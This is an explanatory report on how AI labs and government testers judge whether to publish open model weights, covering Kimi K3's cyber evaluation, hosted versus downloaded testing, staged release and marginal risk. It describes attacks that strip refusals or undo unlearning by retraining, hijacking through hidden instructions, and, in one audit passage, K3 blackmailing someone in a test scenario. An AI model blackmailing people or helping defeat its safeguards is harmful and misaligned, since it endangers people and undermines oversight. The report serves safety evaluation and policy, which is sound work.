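On July 23, 2026, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. People had been using K3 on Moonshot's servers for a week, and the weights were due four days later. The government testers could measure the hacking ability of K3 as Moonshot served it, but they couldn't alter the model, which anyone with the right hardware would be able to do once the weights were public.

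### Two tests of hacking ability

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Each uses a recent flaw in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from that flaw. Testers check which of 16 stages it reaches, from triggering the flaw to a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. CAISI's score is the share of all these stages that a model reaches, so a model can score 32% without completing a full exploit.

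The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
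| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

(The 76% comes from The Decoder's report on the study.)

K3's ten attempts on the network varied a lot. One reached step 32 and the average was 17, so the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average.

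UK AISI and CAISI's main conclusion was that K3 performed well below the newest closed models. For a model that people would soon be able to download, the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, and its weights were already public. K3 beat it on both tests. K3 also completed a network attack that four publicly released models, all closed, had completed in the institutes' earlier testing. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The marginal risk of publishing K3 was therefore greater than the comparison with closed models suggests.

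K3's distance from closed models also depends on which ones it is compared with. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), two closed models already on sale, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 40.7% and 38.1% on ExploitBench. K3's 32% is not far below those scores. The comparison is rough, because the same report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, about three points lower than in the joint study. That difference is roughly a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2, and neither document gives a reason for it.

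### K3 did not refuse

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. This is the study's most solid finding, because it does not depend on comparing K3 with other models or estimating how it would do on harder tasks. It also applies to the published weights, since a model that attempts these tasks on its developer's service, with whatever filters the developer runs, will also attempt them on someone else's computer.

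The institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards (filters and other checks around a model) switched off, to measure the most each model could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's scores came from the kind of service that paying customers used, so the results table understates how useful K3 was to an ordinary attacker compared with the closed models.

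The joint study reports only tasks presented as technical work, so K3 may respond differently to openly malicious requests, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks as technical work.

### How firm the numbers are

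UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual hacking tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but didn't say what the difficulty was. Moonshot's service was overloaded that week, which might have been part of the reason.

The shortage of tests made K3's overall rating less certain. To put models that have taken different tests on one scale, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and then finds the values that best fit the results:

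Chance that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI stretches this scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. For other models, CAISI estimated θ from several kinds of hacking task. For K3 it had only ExploitBench, whose flaws all come from one piece of browser software, so a model unusually good or bad at browser flaws would get a misleading overall rating. The institutes reported a wider margin of error for K3 for this reason, though that doesn't fully account for testing only one skill.

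Small samples add uncertainty. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, a model that could fully exploit 7% of such flaws would still fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty. On the network, one complete run in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

If the true success rate is 10%, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At the average input price worked out earlier for coding work, $0.57 per million tokens, a run that used all 100 million tokens would cost about $57 plus charges for output, so 22 runs might cost over $1,250. The developer could notice and stop these attempts only on a hosted service.

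A real network would be harder to attack in other ways. The simulated one had no defenders or defensive software, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty. Its designers had also built in a way to complete the attack. On a guarded network, defenders would probably notice 22 clumsy attempts long before one succeeded.

Some limits of these tests can make a model look less capable than it is. In July, UK AISI reported that models score higher when testers raise the cap on computing, and an attacker can set a higher cap than 100 million tokens. UK AISI's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warned that a model's progress through a network doesn't show why it gets stuck. It may lack a hacking skill or lose track of a long plan. People can often improve long-term planning with better software around the model, and they start building that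 software as soon as the weights are public.

### The release went ahead

Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised, and nothing on record shows that the study affected its decision. UK AISI and CAISI mentioned the planned date in their opening sentence and did not recommend postponing the release. Moonshot announced no changes to K3 in the remaining four days, and it had never said what test result would make it delay the release.

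Moonshot released the weights on schedule, but that doesn't prove it would have ignored a worse result. The main conclusion was fairly reassuring, so a careful developer might have gone ahead too. If K3 had matched the best closed models, the same four days would have shown whether the hosted trial worked as a safety measure, but with these results it's impossible to tell.

In October, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with frontier closed models, much as the two institutes had compared K3 in July. The study may have influenced Moonshot, but the company did not mention it as a reason, and general alarm about AI hacking is an equally good explanation.

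The institutes updated their page on August 12, after the weights were out, without saying what had changed.

### What a hosted test can't separate

A tester who sends questions to a hosted model gets answers from a whole system. The developer may have put a filter in front of the model, in which case the tester sees only what the filter lets through.

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, ran the same tests on Moonshot's service and on the published weights, which another company hosted without Moonshot's filter. Moonshot's service appeared to refuse 70% of harmless questions, compared with 4% for the weights. Most of the service's apparent refusals were empty replies, which Agarwal attributed to the filter. For unsafe questions, the refusal rates were 98% on the service and 86.5% on the weights. A tester with access only to the service would have judged K3 far too cautious and credited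 the model with more protection than the published weights provided.

The audit found large differences in other behaviour too. In an invented scenario that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, K3 did so in 4% of hosted runs and in 22% to 26% of runs on the weights. These figures are less reliable because Agarwal worked alone. The hosted version also had its reasoning mode on while the other had it off, so the filter may not be the cause of the gap.

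Hosted testing also depends on the host's permission. While Agarwal was running biology questions through OpenAI's models for comparison, OpenAI withdrew the account's access because of prohibited biological use. Nobody can cut off a tester who runs the model on their own computers. The host can also see every question, so a developer could in principle train its next model on a test meant to stay private.

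### What changes when testers can alter the model

The larger gap is that people who download a model can retrain it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much this matters and noted that Meta had reported no such tests before it published Llama 2 and Llama 3.

They used eight published methods to make Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, "unlearn" hazardous biology. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five changed only the questions, which any user of a hosted model could do. Six changed the model itself, either by adjusting its weights or by interfering with its internal calculations.

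The original model correctly answered 70% of the questions on a hazardous-biology quiz. The best unlearning method cut that to 26%, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. Changing the questions raised the score to at most 28%, so a tester using hosted access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But changing the model itself raised the score to as much as 66%.

Undoing the unlearning also took little training. Every retraining attack used at most 16 small updates to the weights and 128 examples, and a single update often recovered much of the lost score. One unlearning method resisted the attacks, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

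Che and colleagues conclude that the worst behaviour testers find is only a minimum, and that the real worst case could be much worse. This applies to every test through a hosted service, so finding a danger in such a test is more reliable evidence than finding none. The finding that K3 would attempt attacks also applied to the published model, but the finding that it failed to complete an exploit applied only to K3 as Moonshot had trained it.

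Altering the model can also help testers assess hosted models. In 64 of the 65 unlearned versions, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack. It also matched or beat a private attack developed by UK AISI in 60 of the 65. A developer can use retraining to estimate how badly a hosted model might behave under attacks that nobody has invented yet.

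The experiments all used versions of one small model, and K3 has about 350 times as many parameters. They also involved knowledge that the model had learned and then hidden, and recovering hidden knowledge is easier than teaching something new. K3 probably failed to complete exploits because it lacked the skill. OpenAI's attempt to give gpt-oss extra hacking ability barely worked.

The best evidence that K3 had room to improve is Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training. About three months after K3's launch, it scored more than twice as high as K3 on the company's hacking test, even with the security tasks removed. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a model that large, and the institutes could not attempt it in a week. But a well-funded group that downloaded K3 in July had the same starting point as Moonshot.

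Having the weights also lets testers check whether a developer's safeguards still work after the model is modified. In October, UK AISI reported that filtering hazardous material out of the training data worked as a safeguard for open protein models but might not survive fine-tuning. Moonshot also cut data from K3.1 Pro's training set. Before November 4, nobody outside the company could have tested whether the effect of that cut survives fine-tuning.

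### Fuller tests, after publication

UK AISI had already decided to wait for K3's public weights before running its main comparison. In its study of open models, which Clark (2026) covered in *Import AI 465* on July 20, it said it would then test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. That would have meant 70 hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, as well as simulated networks. By late November, UK AISI's list of posts included no such comparison, though the institute may have run the tests without publishing them.

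Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can test it on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the model on June 16, 2026 without reporting any results of its own on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an AI agent. CAISI downloaded the weights instead of testing through the company's API, which might have given different results, especially for security and safeguards.

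| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Hosted | Downloaded weights on CAISI's servers |
| Published | Four days before the weights | A month after the weights |
| Ability tests reported | Two, both in hacking | Nine, in hacking, software, science and maths |
| Safeguard tests reported | Whether it refused hacking tasks | Refusals in hacking and biology, with and without known tricks |
| Hijacking tests reported | None | Two kinds of attack |
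| Tests on altered versions | None | None |

The wider tests gave a more mixed picture of GLM-5.2 than hacking scores alone would have. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it withstood CAISI's custom attacks better than the other open-weight models in the test. Those hijacking results would be useful to a company deciding whether to let GLM-5.2 read its email, and the K3 study had no comparable results.

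NIST (2026), the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, published these results on July 17, a month after the weights came out, which was too late to affect the release. CAISI had also evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after its release in November 2025. It judged that model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

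CAISI tested its copy of GLM-5.2 with the built-in refusals intact and did not examine what a retrained version could do. It warned that people could remove the refusals, so its safeguard results were a lower bound. Access to the weights made tampering tests possible, but testers still had to choose to run them and have the time and computing power to do so.

A developer could arrange this before publication. Hosted fine-tuning would let approved testers do part of what Che and colleagues did. A developer could also lend the weights to a government institute during the hosted trial. Hosting companies often receive weights before publication, according to Brand, and a testing body could receive them under the same kind of agreement. Each extra recipient raises the chance of a leak, but one or two institutes would add little to the risk from a dozen hosts. Eleven days would still be short,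 because CAISI needed a month for GLM-5.2 without altering the model.

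## How should a lab decide that the evidence is good enough to publish?

After outside testers report their findings, the lab still has to decide whether they justify publishing the weights. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations found no widely adopted standard for that decision. Thinking Machines made one of the fuller attempts at a rule in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on July 31, 2026, sixteen days after the company released the weights of its first model, Inkling.

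### Two questions and a rule

Thinking Machines asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. To judge the model's safety, a lab tests which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get and run it, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. Readiness depends on whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and whether researchers have built tools that use AI for defence.

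The same model can be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next, because the risk depends partly on how well others have prepared for it. A model that is good at finding flaws in old software does less harm once the software's owners have fixed them. Thinking Machines says a lab may later publish a model that it holds back today.

Its rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and to use what the lab learns from one release to decide the next. If the evidence supports hosted fine-tuning but not public weights, the lab should offer hosted fine-tuning rather than keep the model to itself.

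A strict lab would want evidence that the release is safe, while a lenient one would be satisfied if it had looked for danger and found none. These standards can lead to different decisions because tests miss some dangerous behaviour. Che and colleagues' experiments showed that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find.

Thinking Machines lists several questions it hasn't settled, including what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It has promised a more detailed framework with "stop conditions" but has not yet said what evidence would stop a release.

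### What each stage is for

Thinking Machines gives each group that receives early access a particular job:

| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Use the hosted model early | Find weaknesses, patch systems and anticipate misuse | Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the model | Build tools that detect and block attacks | The team that won a US military research agency's AI hacking-defence contest fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws |
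| Vetted safety researchers | Inspect and alter the model's insides | Learn how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become | Researchers with open weights found that they could switch off refusals by changing one direction in a model's internal calculations |
| The public | Use the hosted model under monitoring | Show what misuse to expect once the controls come off | None |

Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to responsible disclosure in computer security. OpenAI used the same comparison for GPT-2, and the EFF rejected it. The comparison fits better here, because a company that learns of a flaw in its browser can fix it before attackers get the model. It fits biology less well, because vaccines and other defences take much longer to produce than a software update.

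Each time a lab widens access, more people get a chance to misuse the model. Thinking Machines proposes to manage this risk with monitoring, vetting and hosted fine-tuning. It also says the stages have to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model goes out of date as stronger models appear.

Strict limits on training data make the hosted fine-tuning stage safer but less informative. Thinking Machines counts the developer's ability to keep safeguards in place as an advantage of this stage, but doesn't discuss the tradeoff. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer preparing to publish the weights usually won't want to restrict the data people train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse. If a lab blocks harmful training data and then sees little misuse, it has learned mostly that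 its limits work, and those limits will disappear when it publishes the weights.

Casper and colleagues also describe more experimental steps between hosted access and publication. A developer could run part of the model on the user's computer and keep the rest on its own server, or lock the model to particular secure hardware. Neither method is ready for large models. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and researchers don't yet know how much harder reconstruction becomes as the hidden part grows.

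### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines skipped these stages with Inkling, launching the model and publishing its weights on the same day, July 15, 2026 (Hugging Face, *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, 2026). All of the safety testing that could affect the decision to publish the weights therefore took place before launch, as it had for gpt-oss.

The company first ran its own tests, which covered:

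- knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of hacking, and whether the model could put that knowledge to use;
- direct requests for harmful content, and harmful behaviour when the model could use tools;
- harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

Four outside organisations then had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

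Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and performed much like existing open-weight models. The company concluded from all three kinds of test that publishing Inkling would probably not add significantly to the risk from open-weight models already available.

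Inkling's ordinary test scores make this believable. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares it with several open models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for a month. GLM-5.2 scored higher on all ten reasoning, coding and agent tests for which the card gives both models' results. Thinking Machines was selling a model that customers could adapt, and it told Axios that Inkling wasn't the strongest model available (*Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

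The evidence on dangerous abilities is harder to judge because Thinking Machines published its conclusions about Inkling without the scores. OpenAI included the results in its study of gpt-oss, so outsiders could see that the model beat existing open models on one laboratory test. They can't check Inkling for a similar exception. Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

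Thinking Machines' fine-tuning test also seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI removed the model's refusals and then trained it further in biology and hacking, while Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals. Removing refusals tests what Inkling already knew but not what an attacker could teach it, and this gap matters more for a model designed for customisation. Still, Thinking Machines did more than most developers. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release.

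Thinking Machines also acknowledged in the model card that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or put indirectly. It said any open-weight model would do the same, and advised companies to add filters. Filters protect the customers of companies that install them, but an attacker running the model at home would leave them out.

### The smaller model and the next generation

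Thinking Machines announced Inkling-Small alongside Inkling but held back its weights until testing was complete. It published them on July 30, fifteen days later.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same safety conclusion in almost the same words, but many more people can afford to run this model. Its compressed version runs on a single data-centre chip, while the compressed Inkling needs four. A lab that compared only abilities would find little difference between the two. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion, yet it scored higher on all four coding tests for which the card reports both. Thinking Machines says it considered whether the models' accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use, but it does not report how it assessed this.

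A lab can't fully determine before release how much hardware people will need to run its model, because others keep finding ways to reduce it. Hugging Face reported that the software company Unsloth had produced a version of Inkling that was 86% smaller but somewhat less accurate.

Thinking Machines applied its staged approach from the start of a launch when it offered Inkling 2 Small on Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, but kept the weights closed (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, November 5, 2026). It intended to publish them the following week under the Apache 2.0 licence, once outside safety testing and red-teaming were complete. In the meantime, customers could fine-tune the model but not download their altered versions, because that would have released the weights early.

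The order differed from the one in the July framework, because the public could use and fine-tune Inkling 2 Small immediately, while outside testers were still at work. Early versions had also appeared in OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha, but Thinking Machines describes that trial as a test of coding performance. The company tied publication of the weights to the completion of the outside tests and did not name a result that would prevent it. It planned to publish a week later, with the tests unfinished, so it presumably expected to pass them.

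### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Thinking Machines based its decision on marginal risk, as other labs have done. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta said it was releasing the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model that writes and analyses code because it had found that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those in the "current AI ecosystem".

The labs don't all compare their models with the same thing:

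| Model | What the developer compared it with |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Existing open-weight models, and a fixed danger level called High |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Existing open-weight models |
| Code World Model (Meta) | The "current AI ecosystem" |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | The "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, which closed models set |

A test for added risk is easier to pass when the baseline includes closed models, because a lab could then publish weights far more capable than anything people can download and still report no added risk. Existing open-weight models are the better baseline, as the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, and Thinking Machines used them.

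Even the better baseline rises with every release. Suppose labs agree never to publish a model more than 5% more dangerous than the best one already available for download. Every release passes. After fifteen releases, each at the limit, the best downloadable model is about twice as dangerous as at the start:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

The 5% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on that number. Each lab can follow the rule honestly while the total risk rises to a level none of them would have accepted in one step. Mowshowitz raised this concern about gpt-oss, and OpenAI's GPT-2 releases had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

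Several things make the baseline rise faster. One careless lab can raise it for every careful lab, because whatever it publishes becomes the new standard of comparison. Two labs that publish in the same week can each measure against older models and ignore the other's release. One lab can also publish a more capable model that is expensive to run, and another can then make that capability cheap, though each step may look minor by itself.

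Developers also use published models to build new ones. Axios reported that Thinking Machines had trained Inkling partly on data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A new release raises the standard of comparison and can therefore also make the next model cheaper to build.

A lab can reply that it controls only its own decision. If a model adds little to what attackers can already download, publishing it does little harm, while withholding it would deprive researchers and companies of its benefits and protect almost nobody. Thinking Machines made this argument for Inkling, noting that models of equal or greater strength were already available and that defenders were already dealing with them.

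That reply is sound for a model that trails the best open ones, as Inkling did, but weaker for a lab that leads them, since every increase in the baseline comes from the leading lab. A fixed danger level, like the one OpenAI used alongside its comparison, addresses this problem because it doesn't change when another lab publishes. But once another lab has published a model above that level, withholding a similar one achieves little, so a fixed level works best if the leading open-weight labs all adopt the same one.

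A leading lab could also try to remove dangerous capabilities from a model before publishing it. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, so a lab could leave those out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out entire scientific fields has produced safeguards that survive later tampering, while filtering narrow topics has not, and OpenAI's filtering had no measurable effect on gpt-oss. Even a model with no knowledge of a subject can answer questions about it if a user supplies the textbook. Hacking skills are even harder to remove, because attackers and defenders need many of the same ones.

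### Tiers of access

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that labs decide by fixed thresholds. Most models would stay open, while those that exceed "defined safety thresholds" but have clear scientific value would go only to people who qualify. A lab could let credentialed researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet the scientists who use their records. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the files. The Centre also says that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

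The Centre leaves the thresholds open and wants government AI safety institutes to lead the work of setting them, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A lab would then make a safety case, a structured argument from test evidence that a release meets them.

Common thresholds would deal with a problem that no lab can solve alone. In the Centre's example from 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general ability tests. The Centre concedes that those tests didn't measure weapons risk, so the models may not have been equally dangerous. But no shared test existed that could have settled whether they were.

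Of the two restricted tiers, the sandbox should be more secure than approved downloads because it keeps the model's files on one set of computers, though researchers can do less with the model. Meta tried approved downloads with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within a week. Medical databases are an imperfect guide, because a leaked model is useful to far more people than leaked health records.

The Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance on deploying AI models advised developers of the most advanced models to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider open release only once they were confident they could manage the risks. A lab can decide to start this way before it has any test results, because it only needs to know that its model is among the most advanced.

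The three approaches can lead to different decisions about the same model:

| | What leads to restricted access | A dangerous model with no downloadable equal | An equally dangerous model when similar ones are already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Evidence of material added risk | Restrict | Probably publish |
| Centre for Future Generations | Exceeding a set threshold | Restrict | Restrict |
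| Partnership on AI | Being among the most advanced models | Restrict at first, if it is that advanced | Restrict at first, if it is still that advanced |

The Partnership's trigger is the easiest to apply but also the crudest, because a small specialised model could be dangerous without being generally advanced. The Centre's would stop the gradual climb, but it would also block models whose release changes little. Thinking Machines' rule would allow those models but would not stop the climb.

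### What a wait is worth

Labs also have to decide whether to spend more time gathering evidence. A simple model shows when that is worthwhile. Let:

- B be the benefit of publishing the weights;
- H be the harm that publishing causes if the model is dangerous;
- p be the chance that it is dangerous;
- s be the chance that, if it is dangerous, testing detects this and the lab stops the release;
- c be the cost of the delay.

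Assume for now that testing never raises a false alarm. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Result of publishing now | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is harmless | 1 − p | B | B − c |
| It is dangerous and the lab publishes anyway | p × (1 − s) | B − H | B − H − c |
| It is dangerous and the lab stops the release | p × s | B − H | −c |

Waiting costs c in every row. It helps only in the last one, where the lab gives up B but avoids H, a gain of H − B. So waiting is better when:

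p × s × (H − B) > c

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of release is 100, the harm from releasing a dangerous model is 2,000, the chance that the model is dangerous is 2%, the chance that testing catches the danger is 50%, and the loss from delay is 3. Waiting to test then avoids an expected net harm of 0.02 × 0.5 × (2,000 − 100) = 19, well above 3, so the lab should wait. It should wait even if testing would stop only one dangerous model in ten, since the expected net harm avoided would then be 3.8.

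If similar models are already public, so that publishing this one adds harm of only 150, the left side falls to 0.02 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.5, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it supports publishing a model like Inkling promptly.

If similar models are already public, this one probably adds less benefit too, so less is lost by delaying it. Suppose the benefit falls to 10 and the loss from delay to 0.3. The left side becomes 0.02 × 0.5 × 140 = 1.4, which is more than 0.3, so waiting is worthwhile again. A lab should measure harm and benefit against the same baseline, because if it counts only the added harm but the whole benefit, it will publish too readily. Inkling's added benefit wasn't close to zero, since it offered extras such as audio input.

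### When a wait buys no safety

The chance of a stop, s, depends on how likely the tests are to detect the danger and how likely the lab is to act on what they find. If no result could make the lab stop, s is zero however good the tests are, so the left side is also zero and the delay adds no safety by this route.

Acting on test results can matter more than testing well. In the first example, a lab whose tests catch 90% of dangerous models, but which acts on the results only one time in ten, has an s of 0.09. The left side is then 3.42, barely more than the cost of waiting. If a lab's tests catch half of dangerous models and it always acts on the results, the left side is 19.

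Stop conditions matter because outsiders can't observe s directly. If a lab names in advance the result that would make it withhold the weights, others can check whether it keeps its word. Thinking Machines named no such result for Inkling. Moonshot named none for Kimi K3 either, and released the weights four days after two governments published their tests.

A wait can still reduce harm without any chance of a stop, if defenders use the time. Let g be the share of the harm that they prevent by preparing. With s at zero, waiting is better when:

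p × g × H > c

With the first example's figures, 0.02 × 2,000 = 40, so g has to exceed 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. This corresponds to Thinking Machines' question about whether the world is ready. It only works if defenders receive the model before everyone else and have something to fix. An announced release date alone gives them no head start.

The best length for a wait depends on how quickly s, the chance of catching a dangerous model, grows with testing time. Suppose eleven days of testing costs 3 and gives a 20% chance, while a month costs 8 and gives 50%. The expected benefits are 7.6 and 19, so the net gains are 4.6 for the short wait and 11 for the long one. If a month gave only a 30% chance, its net gain would be 11.4 − 8 = 3.4, and the lab should choose the short wait.

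### What false alarms change

Real tests sometimes make a harmless model look dangerous. Let f be the chance that this happens and the lab stops the release. It then loses the benefit of a model it should have published, so the condition becomes:

p × s × (H − B) > c + (1 − p) × f × B

In the first example, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the right side from 3 to 7.9, still below the left side's 19. At 20%, the right side reaches 22.6, and the lab would do better to publish immediately. The two sides are equal at about 16%.

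False alarms also affect how a lab should read a bad result. Out of 1,000 models like the one in the first example, 20 are dangerous and testing stops 10 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also stops 49 of the 980 harmless ones. So about five out of six of the stopped models would be harmless. A lab that noticed this might start to ignore its tests, which would lower s.

Those figures assume that a stop is permanent, but a lab that stops a release can test again, fix the model or offer it on its own servers in the meantime. Suppose the lab loses only 10 from the further delay after a false alarm, instead of the full benefit of 100. Even at a false-alarm rate of 20%, the right side is then only about 5, and waiting is clearly better. Because a lab can reverse a mistaken stop after some delay but can't reverse a mistaken release, it can use somewhat oversensitive tests as long as it is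 willing to look again.

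## How does staging compare with immediate publication and with closed access?

A staged release works like closed access until the weights are out, after which it is the same as immediate publication. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's newest flagship for 99 days, from July 16 to October 23, 2026, and Moonshot kept the weights to itself for 11 of them. A wait that short is worthwhile only if someone uses it to do something that would be impossible or pointless later, and the usual example is preparing defences against attack.

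### The three policies side by side

| | Weights on the first day | Staged publication | Permanent hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting mistakes | Only by publishing a new version | For all users during the wait, then only by a new version | For all users at any time |
| Detecting misuse | Very little | During the wait | As long as the service runs |
| Access for researchers | Full from the start | Through the developer's servers, then full | Whatever the developer allows |
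| Users' independence | Full, for those with the hardware | None during the wait, then full | None |
| Price | Hosts compete from the start | One seller, then competition | One seller, limited only by rival models |
| Concentration of power | Spreads to anyone with enough chips | The same, a little later | Stays with the developer and its government |

The clearest gain from hosting a model is that the developer can monitor how people use it. According to The Decoder, AI labs know from their usage data that people already try to misuse closed models for cyber and biological attacks. A developer can watch for the same attempts during a hosted trial. But if the developer announces a release date for the weights, someone planning a serious attack can wait eleven days and then work unobserved, so the trial would mostly catch people who are careless or in a hurry.

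Clark, who co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, wrote during K3's trial that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies that can filter requests and check customers. He thought publishing the weights of a model as strong as K3 would "completely change this". He also expected it to lead to a boom in new businesses.

Closed access lets a developer withdraw a model, which is useful for safety but leaves customers dependent on the developer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls, Fortune (2026)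 reported. If the models had been dangerous, the shutdown would have contained them, and no open-weight developer could have done the same. But customers who had built products on Fable 5 suddenly lost access to it because of a dispute they had no part in.

Researchers benefit most when weights are published. UK AISI warns about the risks of open models, but one of its teams studies how models work internally, which partly depends on having the weights. Immediate publication lets that research start at once. Staging delays it by a week or two, but lets outsiders report problems while the developer can still change its mind about publishing.

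Models with published weights are usually cheaper to use, including for attackers. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at UK AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got much less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

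Cheaper open models haven't yet taken much revenue from closed providers, which took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In Mozilla's July 2026 figures, 73% of large companies had adopted closed AI and 57% used open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Many companies therefore use both. Publishing the weights of the largest open models mainly moves power from the developer to a wider but still small group of companies with enough chips to run them.

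### What defenders did with a head start

The main safety argument for delay is that defenders can use the time to fix flaws in their own software. To do that, they need access to the model before everyone else, as Z.ai gave them with GLM-5.3. An ordinary hosted trial doesn't provide this early access.

The largest trial of staging involved a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It instead offered access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

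The partners found flaws quickly. By May 22, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the results included:

- more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the partners' own software;
- 2,000 bugs at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, of which 400 were high or critical;
- 271 flaws that Mozilla found and fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model;
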